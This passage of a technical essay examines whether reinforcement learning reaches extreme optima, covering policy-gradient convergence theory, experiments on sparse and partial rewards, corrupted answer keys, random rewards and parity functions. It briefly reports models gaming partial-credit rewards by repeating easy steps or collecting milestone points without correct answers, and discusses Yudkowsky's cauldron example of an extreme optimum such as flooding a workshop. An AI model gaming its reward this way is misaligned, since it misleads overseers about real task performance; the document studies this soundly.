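Exact gradients are still worth studying, because they show how much of the difficulty remains when sampling luck plays no part. At first sight the theory favors the view that training reaches the optimum. Mei and colleagues proved that softmax policy gradient, the uphill rule used above, converges to the best policy if there is a separate logit for every action in every situation and training has some chance of starting in each situation. For a single choice among several actions, the expected reward after t steps falls short of the best possible by at most

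1/(c²t),

where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point during training. If c is one in a million, this is 10¹²/t. Since rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1, the guarantee is empty for the first trillion steps. Training may well be faster than the bound, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

The best action can also become less likely before it becomes more likely. Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the starting probabilities were 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy first moved toward the second action and took more than 7,000 steps to move away from it. At the swapped starting point, the second action's logit rises more than four times as fast as the best action's, because the second action is five times as likely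 and earns nearly as much. Once the second action dominates, the average reward is close to 0.9, so the best action earns only about 0.1 more than average and its logit rises slowly.

The same formula applies to Yudkowsky's cauldron if training, rather than a planning agent, selects between pouring four buckets and flooding the workshop. Flooding raises the chance of success by 0.0009. If a policy nearly always pours four buckets and floods the workshop one time in a million, the push toward flooding is about 0.000001 × 0.0009, or roughly a billionth. In the two-choice calculation, flooding would take about 1.1 billion time units to become as likely as pouring, even with exact gradients. Flooding is still the optimum, but training would very likely stop long before reaching it.

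Tasks with many steps can be far worse. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a task on which the method needs at least

(c₁/η) × |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

steps to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, where rewards range from −1 to 1. Here |S| is the number of situations, η is the learning rate and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The discount factor γ sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, so 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead matter. The policy starts out choosing evenly among at most three actions, training starts evenly from all situations, and the gradients are exact. Bad luck and a bad starting policy therefore can't explain the delay.

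The task is a chain in which good choices at later links depend on having learned the earlier ones. Li and colleagues show that the time to learn each link is at least on the order of the time for the link two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Leaving constants aside, if one link takes 1,000 steps, the links two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. They designed the task as a worst case, and the theorem doesn't establish how many real tasks resemble it. But it rules out a general guarantee that this method reaches the optimum in a reasonable time.

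Some of the slowness comes from the update rule, not the objective. Cen and Chi (2023), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, explain that softmax policy gradient slows down when the best action's probability is close to zero, and that the number of steps natural policy gradient needs doesn't depend on the number of situations. In the two-answer case, natural policy gradient divides the gradient by p(1 − p), so the logit rises at a constant rate of 1 and covers the distance in 13.8 time units instead of a million. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, analyze another rule, which gives extra weight to actions that are both surprising and better than average. They prove that, for a single choice among several actions, a limiting version of this rule escapes a bad corner in a time that grows only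 logarithmically with the starting ratio of probabilities.

These results substantially affect the exact-gradient argument, but no such rule can reinforce an answer that none of the attempts contains. A popular remedy for poor exploration is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random. Mei and colleagues prove that this speeds up convergence considerably, but the bonus also moves the optimum, so training converges to a somewhat different policy. They add that the bonus encourages exploration without regard to what the learner does not yet know.

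Training can fail altogether to converge to the best policy when it never visits some situations. In another example from Mei and colleagues, a policy faces several unrelated choices, one of which never comes up in training. The gradient for that choice is always zero, so if training starts near a policy that gets only that choice wrong, it settles on that policy.

### Training results by starting probability

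Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the role of coverage in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They rewarded language models for producing one exact line from a film, about life and a box of chocolates. Outputs containing the whole line received a reward of up to 1, with a deduction for extra words, and all other outputs received 0.

They trained four models, each in its original form and in a primed form. To make the primed form, they first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of film quotes in which the target line appeared 20% of the time. The table shows the probability of the line before and after reinforcement learning, measured on 10,000 outputs.

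| Model | Original, before | Original, after | Primed, before | Primed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |

Comparisons down a column mix the effect of the starting probability with differences between models. Comparisons along a row are cleaner, and they show the same pattern. The largest model learned nothing from its original starting point but reached a perfect score after priming made it more likely to produce the line. Clay and colleagues also trained a third version of each model to avoid the line, and all four started at 0.00% and stayed there.

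The original Qwen2-7B's reward stayed nearly flat for about 40 steps before rising sharply, as one would expect from a push that grows with p. At a success rate of 3.52%, about a quarter of groups of eight would contain a success, compared with fewer than one in 25 at 0.48%. Clay and colleagues describe the 0.48% case as a failure, although its success rate rose twentyfold and might have kept rising with more training. Even where the recorded rate is 0.00%, the true probability is above zero, because a softmax never gives any output a probability of exactly zero. A true rate of one in 100,000 would usually produce no successes in 10,000 outputs. The optimum was therefore still reachable in principle, though there was no sign of this in the training run.

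Mathematics was harder than the film line. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The task was to count the pairs of whole numbers x and y from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0, and the answer is 117. The model began with a success rate of 3.92%, slightly higher than Qwen2-7B had on the film line, but a sparse reward raised it only to 10.2%. A primed version went from 26.6% to 85.9%. The starting success rate therefore matters a great deal, but there is no fixed threshold above which training succeeds.

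### Credit for partial progress

When Clay and colleagues rewarded partial progress on the same problem, the success rate rose from 3.92% to 92.2%. The algorithm and starting model were capable of the higher rate, but they needed a reward that distinguished better failures from worse ones.

They put considerable work into that signal. A second language model checked each solution for five milestones, such as setting up the factorization and subtracting the shared pair. The milestones earned 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, with more for later steps so that the model would not stop at the early ones. The right answer earned 1, and the near miss of 118 earned 0.6. The scheme also deducted 0.3 from solutions that repeated steps without reaching the right answer, since models trained on partial credit often repeat easy steps to collect it. Someone has to know how to solve the problem to write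 such a reward, which gives the model more information than a right-or-wrong grade but less than the answer itself.

Partial credit also had limits. The version trained to avoid the right answer still got 0% of its final answers right, though its average reward climbed to about 0.6. The scheme gives that reward for reaching all five milestones without the right answer, or for answering 118, so the model seems to have learned only to earn partial credit. On the film line, Clay and colleagues gave credit for outputs within a few character changes of the target. This took Qwen3-1.7B from 0.48% to 48.8%, but Qwen2-1.5B from 0.31% to only 7.0%. Qwen3-8B, which had no successes at the start, stayed at 0%. They conclude that a dense enough reward can teach behavior that the starting model has almost no chance of producing. Their own successes are less dramatic, since they began at 0.48% and 3.92%.

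The argument about extreme optima therefore depends as much on how behavior short of the extreme is rewarded as on the extreme itself. A reward for every liter of water poured is dense, so a robot that accidentally spills an extra bucket gets slightly more reward, and training can reinforce the spilling. If a reward is given only for completing an elaborate scheme, with nothing for completing half of it, training would probably not change a model that never attempts the scheme.

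### A search task that starts from zero

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, looked for a way to train a model that starts with no successes. Their task uses a network of numbered points in which ten branches, each ten points long, lead out from a central point. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, receives a list of connections and has to write down the path from the center to a given endpoint. It can reason before answering, so in principle it could try the branches one by one until it found the right one.

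The researchers tried four training methods, three of which are meant to help with difficult problems. The other was a simple method related to GRPO. VinePPO scores each step of a solution by restarting the model before and after that step and comparing how often the new attempts succeed. Progress Rewards does much the same but uses a different model for the new attempts. Best-of-N fine-tuning aims for at least one success among several attempts, which is meant to encourage variety. All four methods worked on a small version of the task with three branches of three points, where the starting model succeeded about 20% of the time, but their success rates ended at zero on the large version.

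VinePPO failed because, when none of the restarted attempts succeeds, the success rate is zero before and after every step, so no step earns credit. Progress Rewards failed at first for the same reason. Prakash and Buvanesh then supplied helper models that already solved the large task 65% or 85% of the time. About half of the steps or more then received a nonzero score, but the trained model still failed and often fell into repeating characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers behaved too differently from the model in training for their scores to be useful. Best-of-N fine-tuning produced very large penalties when almost every attempt failed. These penalties also pushed the model into repetition, unless the researchers restrained the model so strongly that it learned nothing.

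This is consistent with the 92% that Clay and colleagues reached with partial credit. Their milestones came from a known solution, so a failed attempt could still score points. VinePPO calculates partial credit from the model's own later successes, so it can't give any when the model never succeeds.

Changing the training problems did solve the large task. Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in an equal number of easier problems, with five branches of five points, and kept the plain algorithm and the 0-or-1 reward. The model could solve some of the easier problems, and what it learned from them carried over to the large task. Indeed, the 65% helper had trained only on the easier problems.

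Not every kind of easy problem helped. With two branches of five points, the model learned to check two branches and then commit to an answer. With five branches of only two points, it learned to look up the answer in the list and never learned to backtrack. In both cases the average training reward leveled off at about one half, because the model solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the rest. A model trained on all four kinds of problem together learned to solve them all, so a designer need not know in advance which difficulty is right. However, the experiment used one small model and one artificial task, and some of the problems in the mixture still had to be easy enough for the model to solve.

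A network can fit random labels without first learning easier tasks, because it can fit each label almost independently of the others. On the search task, however, the model could reach the optimum only by using a skill it had learned elsewhere, and nothing in the large task's objective indicated what that skill was.

### Whether training exceeds the starting model

Researchers disagree about how far this dependence goes. Yue and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning with current methods mostly makes a language model more reliable at what it could already do. They compare a base model, before reinforcement learning, with its trained version using pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which can be close to 1 for large k even when p is small.

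The trained models did better at k = 1, but as k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up with and then overtook them on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues checked the base models' solutions by hand and found at least one sound line of reasoning for most of the hardest problems those models solved. They also found that a base model assigned high probability to solutions its trained version had written, but they tested this on only two problems.

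In their experiments, training raised the share of correct single attempts on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, far short of the near-perfect training scores on random labels. On new problems of the same kind, the base model's success rate with 256 attempts was more than 40 percentage points above the trained models' single-attempt rate for all six algorithms tested. Much of the missing reward was for answers the base model could already find with enough attempts, but training didn't make the model find them reliably.

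In contrast, Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model, trained on full solutions written by a stronger model, beat its base model at every k. This fits the calculation at the start, because training on a written solution restores the supervised push of 1 − p on each token. Yue and colleagues also leave open the possibility that better exploration, longer training or tasks with many rounds of interaction could let reinforcement learning go further.

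Cai and colleagues tried to show that it can. In each of three rounds, they gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the ones it could barely solve or not solve at all. A stronger model then wrote solutions to 20 of those problems, and the researchers trained the model on these solutions before returning to ordinary reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models and three sets of test problems, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. However, 38 cases that the base models had solved became unsolved, leaving 350 unsolved in total.

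The method needs too few written solutions to be copying a teacher problem by problem. But those solutions are still supervised examples, so the result does not show that a sparse reward can cross the boundary alone. Results for plain reinforcement learning also varied widely around their average. On the 2025 AIME problems, it raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 from 12.2% to 36.7%, a larger gain than the curriculum produced. On another set, it lowered a Llama model's pass@256 from 73.6% to 55.4%. Given the Qwen3-8B gain, the claim that reinforcement learning never extends what a model can solve looks too strong.

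Clay and colleagues present their 92% on the AIME problem as evidence against Yue and colleagues, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. A model that succeeds 3.92% of the time will almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts, so by the pass@256 standard the base model could already solve it. The experiment does show that partial credit can turn a rare success into a dependable one where a sparse reward barely changes the success rate.

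More recent work suggests that the change is small but not trivial. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning. Training had raised single-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write solutions but inserted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 tokens in an average solution, and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% by itself. Exaggerating the base model's existing preferences brought no consistent gain on these problems, so training had done more than increase the probability of solutions that were already likely.

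Combining the two models also kept more variety. Given 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. The trained model therefore failed all 256 attempts on more than a third of the problems. If further training included such problems, with groups of eight attempts and a 0-or-1 reward, all eight attempts would fail in nearly every group, and the model would learn nothing from those groups.

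## Reinforcement learning with wrong answers and random rewards

Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train language models on answer keys full of deliberate errors and on random rewards. These experiments are the closest counterparts in reinforcement learning to the random-label experiment. Of the two, only the faulty answer keys give the model something to fit.

### Fixed keys and coin tosses

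Suppose the answer key lists a wrong answer for some problem, and the model earns a reward of 1 whenever it gives that answer. The expected reward is then the probability p̃ of the wrong answer, and its gradient with respect to that answer's logit is p̃(1 − p̃), the same formula as for a right answer. The best policy gives the wrong answer every time, so the key works like the fixed random labels in the original experiment.

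Now suppose that a fair coin decides the reward afresh on every attempt. Every answer then has an expected reward of 1/2, so every policy already has the best possible expected score. The average push on the parameters is zero:

E[r ∇log π(a)] = ½ Σₐ π(a) ∇log π(a) = ½ ∇ Σₐ π(a) = ½ ∇1 = 0.

Here π(a) is the probability of answer a, and the probabilities sum to 1. The supervised equivalent would be to draw new random labels for all the pictures in every epoch. A network could then do no better in the long run than guess evenly among the ten classes.

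### Wrong answers the model never gives

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, sort errors in an answer key by whether the model ever makes them. They call an error inactive if the model never gives the listed wrong answer, in which case the problem only wastes samples. If the model sometimes gives that answer, the error is active and training reinforces the answer. Formally, an error is inactive only if the model's probability of giving the wrong answer is exactly zero. A softmax never assigns a probability of zero, so in practice the boundary depends on how many attempts the model makes.

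They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems and corrupted between 10% and 90% of the answer key. For inactive errors, they replaced the right answers with strings that the model was unlikely to write. For active errors, they used wrong answers that the model had just produced during training. The table gives the model's average scores after training on six sets of mathematics problems and three sets of other questions, mostly about science and general knowledge. Before training, the model averaged 24.8 on the mathematics problems and 27.7 on the other questions.

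| Share of key corrupted | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other questions, inactive | Other questions, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

With 90% inactive errors, the model finished far above its starting point even though only 80 problems still had a right answer in the key, whereas with 90% active errors it finished below its starting point. One would expect this difference if training reinforces only answers the model produces. Inactive errors still lowered performance, but not in proportion to their number. The mathematics average fell 5.8 points between 10% and 30% corruption but only 2.5 more between 30% and 90%.

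The experiment has two weaknesses as a counterpart to random-label fitting. The scores come from new problems, so they measure how much the errors harmed the model, not how many of the wrong answers it learned. The active errors also came from the model's latest attempts, so the answer listed for a problem could change from one pass to the next. Training on changing answers may teach a model to be wrong in general without teaching it any particular wrong answer.

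The training curves reveal something that has no parallel in the random-label runs. With half the key corrupted by active errors, the model at first got better at the mislabeled problems, in the sense that its most common answer was more often the true one. Only later did these problems fall behind the correctly labeled ones. Yang and colleagues explain this by the influence of one problem on another, much like the entries Kᵢⱼ in the supervised theory. A step toward the right answer on a correctly labeled problem also makes the right answer more likely on a mislabeled one, because both need the same mathematics. In their theorem, the right answers keep gaining on the wrong ones as long as the corrupted share of the key is below

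ρ_c = γG_c / (γG_c + G_n),

where G_c and G_n are the average strengths of the pushes from clean and corrupted problems, and γ measures how much of a clean push carries over. If the two strengths are equal and γ is 0.5, the limit is one third. The theorem also assumes that the right answer starts out more likely than the wrong one.

Randomly labeled pictures have no such common truth for training to pick up, and interference between them only slows the fit. In reinforcement learning, interference could stop the fit by making a wrong answer so rare that the model no longer gives it.

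### Keys made of the model's own errors

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested fitting more cleanly in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. They trained Qwen and Llama models on up to 2,048 problems in mathematics, science and puzzles about graphs, with up to 90% of the answer key made wrong. For most models, the more answers were wrong, the lower the reward was throughout training. For Llama on mathematics, however, the reward curves were almost the same at every level of corruption. It learned the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones, but it did worse on new problems once half the key was wrong.

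This is the closest that reinforcement learning comes to the random-label result, and two design choices helped the training succeed. First, the wrong answer to each problem was the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Second, Rahman and colleagues had the model try every problem 16 times beforehand and kept only those it solved between 1 and 15 times. They did this to find problems that would give a training signal, and they dropped the smaller models from the graph puzzles because those models solved none in 16 attempts. But the filter also ensured that the model had given at least one wrong answer to every remaining problem. An answer with a probability of one in 16 appears in about 40% of groups of eight attempts, which is often enough for training to reinforce it.

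The matching curves also show only that Llama did about as well on the corrupted keys as on the clean one, not that it reached the maximum reward on them. Rahman and colleagues do report perfect training rewards for Llama in another experiment, which used just eight problems with correct answers. Llama's reward leveled off after 55 updates in that experiment, compared with 302 for a Qwen model that had extra training on mathematical text. When they had a language model judge the written solutions, Llama's reasoning supported its final answer much less often than Qwen's did. They conclude that Llama was memorizing answers, which would explain why it hardly mattered whether the answers were right.

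Qwen models earned lower reward on corrupted keys, but on mathematics and science they kept improving on new problems with up to 70% of the key corrupted, partly because they took up the wrong answers less readily. Rahman and colleagues moved Llama in this direction by training its base version on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on step-by-step solutions. After reinforcement learning on a key with 70% errors, this version did better on new problems than any of the other Llama versions they compared. So, unlike in the random-label experiments, how well a model fit the key depended on its earlier training and not just on its size.

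*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one of them, Zhu and colleagues trained a model with an answer key made up entirely of the model's own errors. This lowered scores on five sets of mathematics problems by an average of 9.8 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for a key with 10% errors. But 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers turned out to be right, because the original key was incomplete or the program comparing answers failed to recognize equivalent ones. Other keys built from model errors may have the same flaw, which would make training look more robust to wrong answers than it is.

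### Gains from random rewards

Corrupted keys and coin tosses lie on a single scale. Let ρ₊ be the chance that a wrong answer earns a reward and ρ₋ the chance that a right one doesn't. Gupta and Joshi give the expected reward as

ρ₊ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) r*,

where r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the first term, so the useful signal shrinks by the factor 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋. If training flips 40% of the rewards, the factor is 0.2. At 50% it is zero, and the reward is a coin toss. In one of the surveyed studies, by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, when training flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. With clean rewards it reached 75.9%. At 50% it learned nothing, as the formula predicts.

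By contrast, in the best-known result on random rewards, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. The first version of the abstract for their paper, *Spurious Rewards*, also reported a gain of 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect answers. The same treatment often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2 (an openly documented family from the Allen Institute for AI).

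Training with random rewards did not optimize the model's objective, because the expected reward was 1/2 both before and after training. The result is therefore not a stronger version of the random-label result. Accuracy on MATH-500 improved, but the reward did not measure it. This raises the question of why updates that average out to zero should move a model in any useful direction.

### Clipping, contamination and model strength

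Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, which limits how much one GRPO update can change a token's probability. At a common setting, the objective gives no credit for raising a token's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value. A token at 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, but a token at 90% can never reach it, because its limit would be 108%. Random rewards can therefore raise the probability of common tokens more than that of rare ones, which strengthens the model's existing behaviors. For example, Qwen2.5-Math often writes out a solution as computer code without running it. Random and other uninformative rewards raised the frequency of this behavior from 65% to over 90%, and *Spurious Rewards* notes that these models do better at mathematics when they use it.

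Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. That ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ordinary part is random and mostly cancels out over many steps. Its total grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so a clipping effect one seventeenth as large would catch up after about 300 steps if it always pointed in the same direction. Their stronger evidence is that accuracy often improved when they switched clipping off and sometimes fell when they left it on.

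Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were already in the text the model learned from. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and correctly answered 53.6%. Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8% and correctly answered 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's completion rate was zero. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have seen. Correct rewards consistently improved its performance, random rewards did not reliably improve it, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined it.

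Part of the 21-point gain may not be an improvement in mathematics. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much worse with questions in the standard chat format than with the bare questions. Much of the apparent improvement came from the model adapting to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu have similar doubts about several such papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, after comparing the reported scores with official or standardized ones.

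Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorization inside the model. During training with incorrect rewards, Qwen assigned increasingly high probability to the answers to MATH-500 problems, but lower probability to the full text, including the questions. The probability it assigned to LiveMathBench answers stayed low. Yan and colleagues traced the recall of memorized answers to a few middle layers, and could raise or lower the model's accuracy on contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening particular neurons there. These results fit contamination well, but accuracy on LiveMathBench also rose slightly, and the gains came on the same problems whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model was learning to set out its solutions properly.

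Chen and colleagues favor the starting model's strength as the explanation for the gains. A model that is usually right produces few wrong answers that a random reward could reinforce. They report that a strong Llama model, trained on the outputs of a better model, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 with random rewards, although that run later collapsed. A smaller Qwen-Math model, which may also be contaminated, did not gain in the same way. But they also report that both the Llama's base model and the model whose outputs it was trained on show contamination on MATH-500, so the comparison can't rule out memorization.

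Their mathematics doesn't predict a gain either. In a group of G attempts with n right answers, correct rewards would put the right answers ahead of the group average by a total of n(G − n)/G. Random rewards lose this amount on average, so the expected push toward right answers is zero. With 12 right answers out of 16, for example, the total and the expected loss are both 3. The push varies less for a stronger model, which may protect it from damage, but some other factor is needed to produce an improvement.

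### Dependence on prompts and on the starting model

Clay and colleagues found that the effect of random rewards also depends on the training questions. They drew each reward at random between 0 and 1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved at mathematics when trained on 100 mathematics problems, as in the original result. When trained on 10,000 varied requests from real chatbot users, it barely improved on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another.

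OLMo 3 did not benefit from either treatment. Training on a broad mixture of prompts made a fine-tuned version's outputs increasingly random, and its scores on mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions all collapsed around step 400. Training on just 100 mathematics problems made its outputs slightly less random, but its accuracy at grade-school arithmetic still fell from 86% to about 32%, while its other abilities remained almost intact. Clay and colleagues conclude that random rewards on a narrow set of prompts strengthen a model's existing tendencies, which helps only if those tendencies are good. But their narrow and broad sets were also different sizes, so some of the contrast in results could come from repeating the same 100 prompts many times.

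In the most careful study so far, *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use random rewards as a measuring tool. They prove that such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement must draw on what is already in the model and its prompts. They took snapshots of OLMo 2 from different points in its original training and gave each one 500 steps of reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic word problems. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three snapshots, the last taken just after training switched from general web text to more selective, task-focused material.

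| Snapshot | Change with true rewards | Change with random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| After 34 billion tokens | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| After 3,896 billion tokens | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| 5 billion tokens after the switch | large gain | +26.8 |

The 26.8-point gain is an average over eight runs with very different results, four of which rose from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%. The average change with random rewards also varied widely across twelve snapshots taken after the switch, from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three snapshots gained more than 10 points.

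The problems were new, so memorized answers can't be the whole explanation, and neither can the quality of the attempts. Mao and colleagues trained the last two snapshots in the table on identical attempts with identical random rewards, 16 times using attempts written by one snapshot and 16 times using attempts written by the other. The later snapshot gained more on average with either source, 4.5 points versus 0.6 with one and 13.7 versus 2.9 with the other. The researchers also replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept an instruction to solve a math problem, one snapshot went from 20.5% to 68.5% in its best run. With random tokens alone, it never got above 23%.

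Contamination and the chat format probably explain much of the original gain on MATH-500, but the OLMo 2 results need another explanation, which nobody has yet established. The argument about arbitrary objectives depends little on which explanation is right. In all these experiments, the reward favored no policy over any other, and the starting model and its prompts determined how training changed the model's behavior. A large change in behavior after reinforcement learning is therefore not by itself evidence that training has optimized its objective.

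### A uniformly random answer key

The results with corrupted keys support part of the argument's second step. As with random labels, a rewarded answer is reinforced just as strongly whether it is right or wrong, and at least one model learned wrong answers as readily as right ones. But those answers came from the model, so the results are evidence only that reinforcement learning can fit arbitrary choices among the answers a model already gives. The zero-reward problem gives reason to doubt that it can fit answers chosen without regard to the model.

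A direct test would assign each problem an answer drawn uniformly at random from a large range, keep those answers fixed during training, and track how often the model gives them. For 2,048 problems with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, the assigned answers would contain about 10 bits each, or about 20,000 bits in all. That is far less than a model with billions of parameters can store, so lack of capacity would not explain a failure to learn them.

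A model that guessed evenly among the thousand numbers would need 1,000 attempts on average to produce the assigned one, or 125 groups of eight for each problem. That would take a lot of compute but could be done. With answers of up to six digits, its chance on each attempt would be one in a million. A real model would often do worse than uniform guessing, because it puts most of its probability on answers that look right. Supervised training on the same key would make a good control. A second comparison could use keys whose answers start at 10%, 1% and 0.1% probability, to see how low that probability can be before learning fails.

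Gupta and Joshi's table of training outcomes includes flipped rewards, leaky tests and answer keys built from model errors, but no uniformly random key. Their survey does cover one study that randomly corrupted labels for models that handle both images and text, and found that the models differed widely in how much corruption they could tolerate. Yang and colleagues' inactive errors resemble random answers in that the model was unlikely to give them. With 90% of the key corrupted this way, the model still gained 11.4 points on new mathematics problems. That suggests it mostly ignored the wrong answers, but counting how many it learned would test this directly.

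## Objectives that need search

Random labels are easy to fit partly because a network can get one label right without getting the others right, and partly because the loss has a known lower bound of zero. Many objectives have neither property. Correct steps in a proof are of little use unless the other steps are also correct, and the designer of a new algorithm rarely knows how fast the best possible one would be. Reaching the optimum of such an objective requires search, and the gradient may carry almost no information about where to look.

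### Codes that are easy to check and hard to solve

A one-way function is quick to compute but, as far as anyone knows, too slow to invert in practice. Let h be a one-way function that turns a 256-bit string x into a 256-bit code h(x). Inverting h means finding a string that produces a given code. For a well-designed h, cryptographers know of no method much better than trying one string after another.

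Suppose first that developers train a network on a table of 50,000 codes and their solutions. This is random-label fitting again. The solutions contain 256 × 50,000 = 12.8 million bits. Small transformers have stored roughly 3.5 bits per parameter, so a network with about four million parameters could store them all. Its training loss would be near zero, but it would be no better at inverting h. The table is easy to fit because its makers didn't have to search for the solutions, but picked them first and computed the codes from them.

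Suppose the developers give the network one new code and a reward of 1 for any string that produces it. If only one string does, a random guess succeeds with a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁷, so the reward is extremely sparse. Partial credit would not help. The developers could reward each guess for the share of its code that matches the target, but changing one bit of x changes about half the bits of h(x), with no usable pattern. A guess with 255 of its 256 bits correct would produce a code that matches about half the target, just as a random string would. Training could respond to differences in reward between guesses, but this would not lead toward the solution.

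The argument so far assumes that h has no hidden weakness. The argument for parity functions doesn't need that assumption, because there is a proof that gradients carry little information about them. Parity functions also show that an objective can need search even when rewards aren't sparse, since every training example comes with its right answer.

### Parity functions

A parity rule labels a string of d bits "odd" or "even" according to how many ones it has in a secret set of positions. If these are the first and third, 110 is odd and 111 is even. The rule is short, but knowing only some of the positions doesn't help predict the label. Someone who knows 14 of 15 is right only half the time, because the missing bit is as likely to flip the answer as not. Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all strings, so a rule with almost all the right positions scores the same as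 one with none of them.

A small network can represent any of these rules. For strings of d bits, one hidden layer of 1.5d neurons is enough, and Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah used 10d in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017). They chose the positions at random and trained the network on labeled random strings. Accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as the strings got longer. At around 30 bits, they saw no improvement over guessing in any reasonable time.

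They explain this failure with a bound on how much the gradient depends on the rule. Let F_h(w) be the average loss over all strings when the rule is h and the network has parameters w. If someone draws h at random from a set H of possible rules, the variance of the gradient is

Var = E‖∇F_h(w) − E∇F_h′(w)‖²,

where the inner average is over all rules h′ in H. For parity rules, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that

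Var ≤ G(w)²/|H|.

Here |H| is the number of rules and G(w)² is an upper limit on the average squared length of ∇p, the gradient of the network's output p.

The reason is easiest to see with squared loss, where the gradient is E[p∇p] − E[h∇p]. Only the second term depends on the rule h, and it measures how strongly the labels correlate with each component of ∇p. The labels of two different parity rules are uncorrelated when written as +1 and −1, so any function's squared correlations with all the rules add up to at most the function's average square. Applied to every component of ∇p, this bound means that the squared lengths of E[h∇p] add up to at most G² over all the rules, so their average is at most G²/|H|.

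With 30 bits there are 2³⁰ rules, or about 1.07 billion. The variance is at most about a billionth of G², so the part of the gradient that depends on the rule is typically no longer than G/33,000. With 50 bits, this limit falls to G/33,000,000, which is around the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Estimating the gradient from a batch of B examples also adds a random error of roughly G/√B. At 30 bits, this error is larger than the part that depends on the rule until the batch contains about a billion examples, as many as there are strings.

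The bound holds for every architecture, so making the network deeper or wider does not avoid it. Narrowing the set of possible rules helps. If the developers know that the rule uses exactly three of the 30 positions, only 4,060 rules are possible, and the informative part of the gradient can be as long as G/64.

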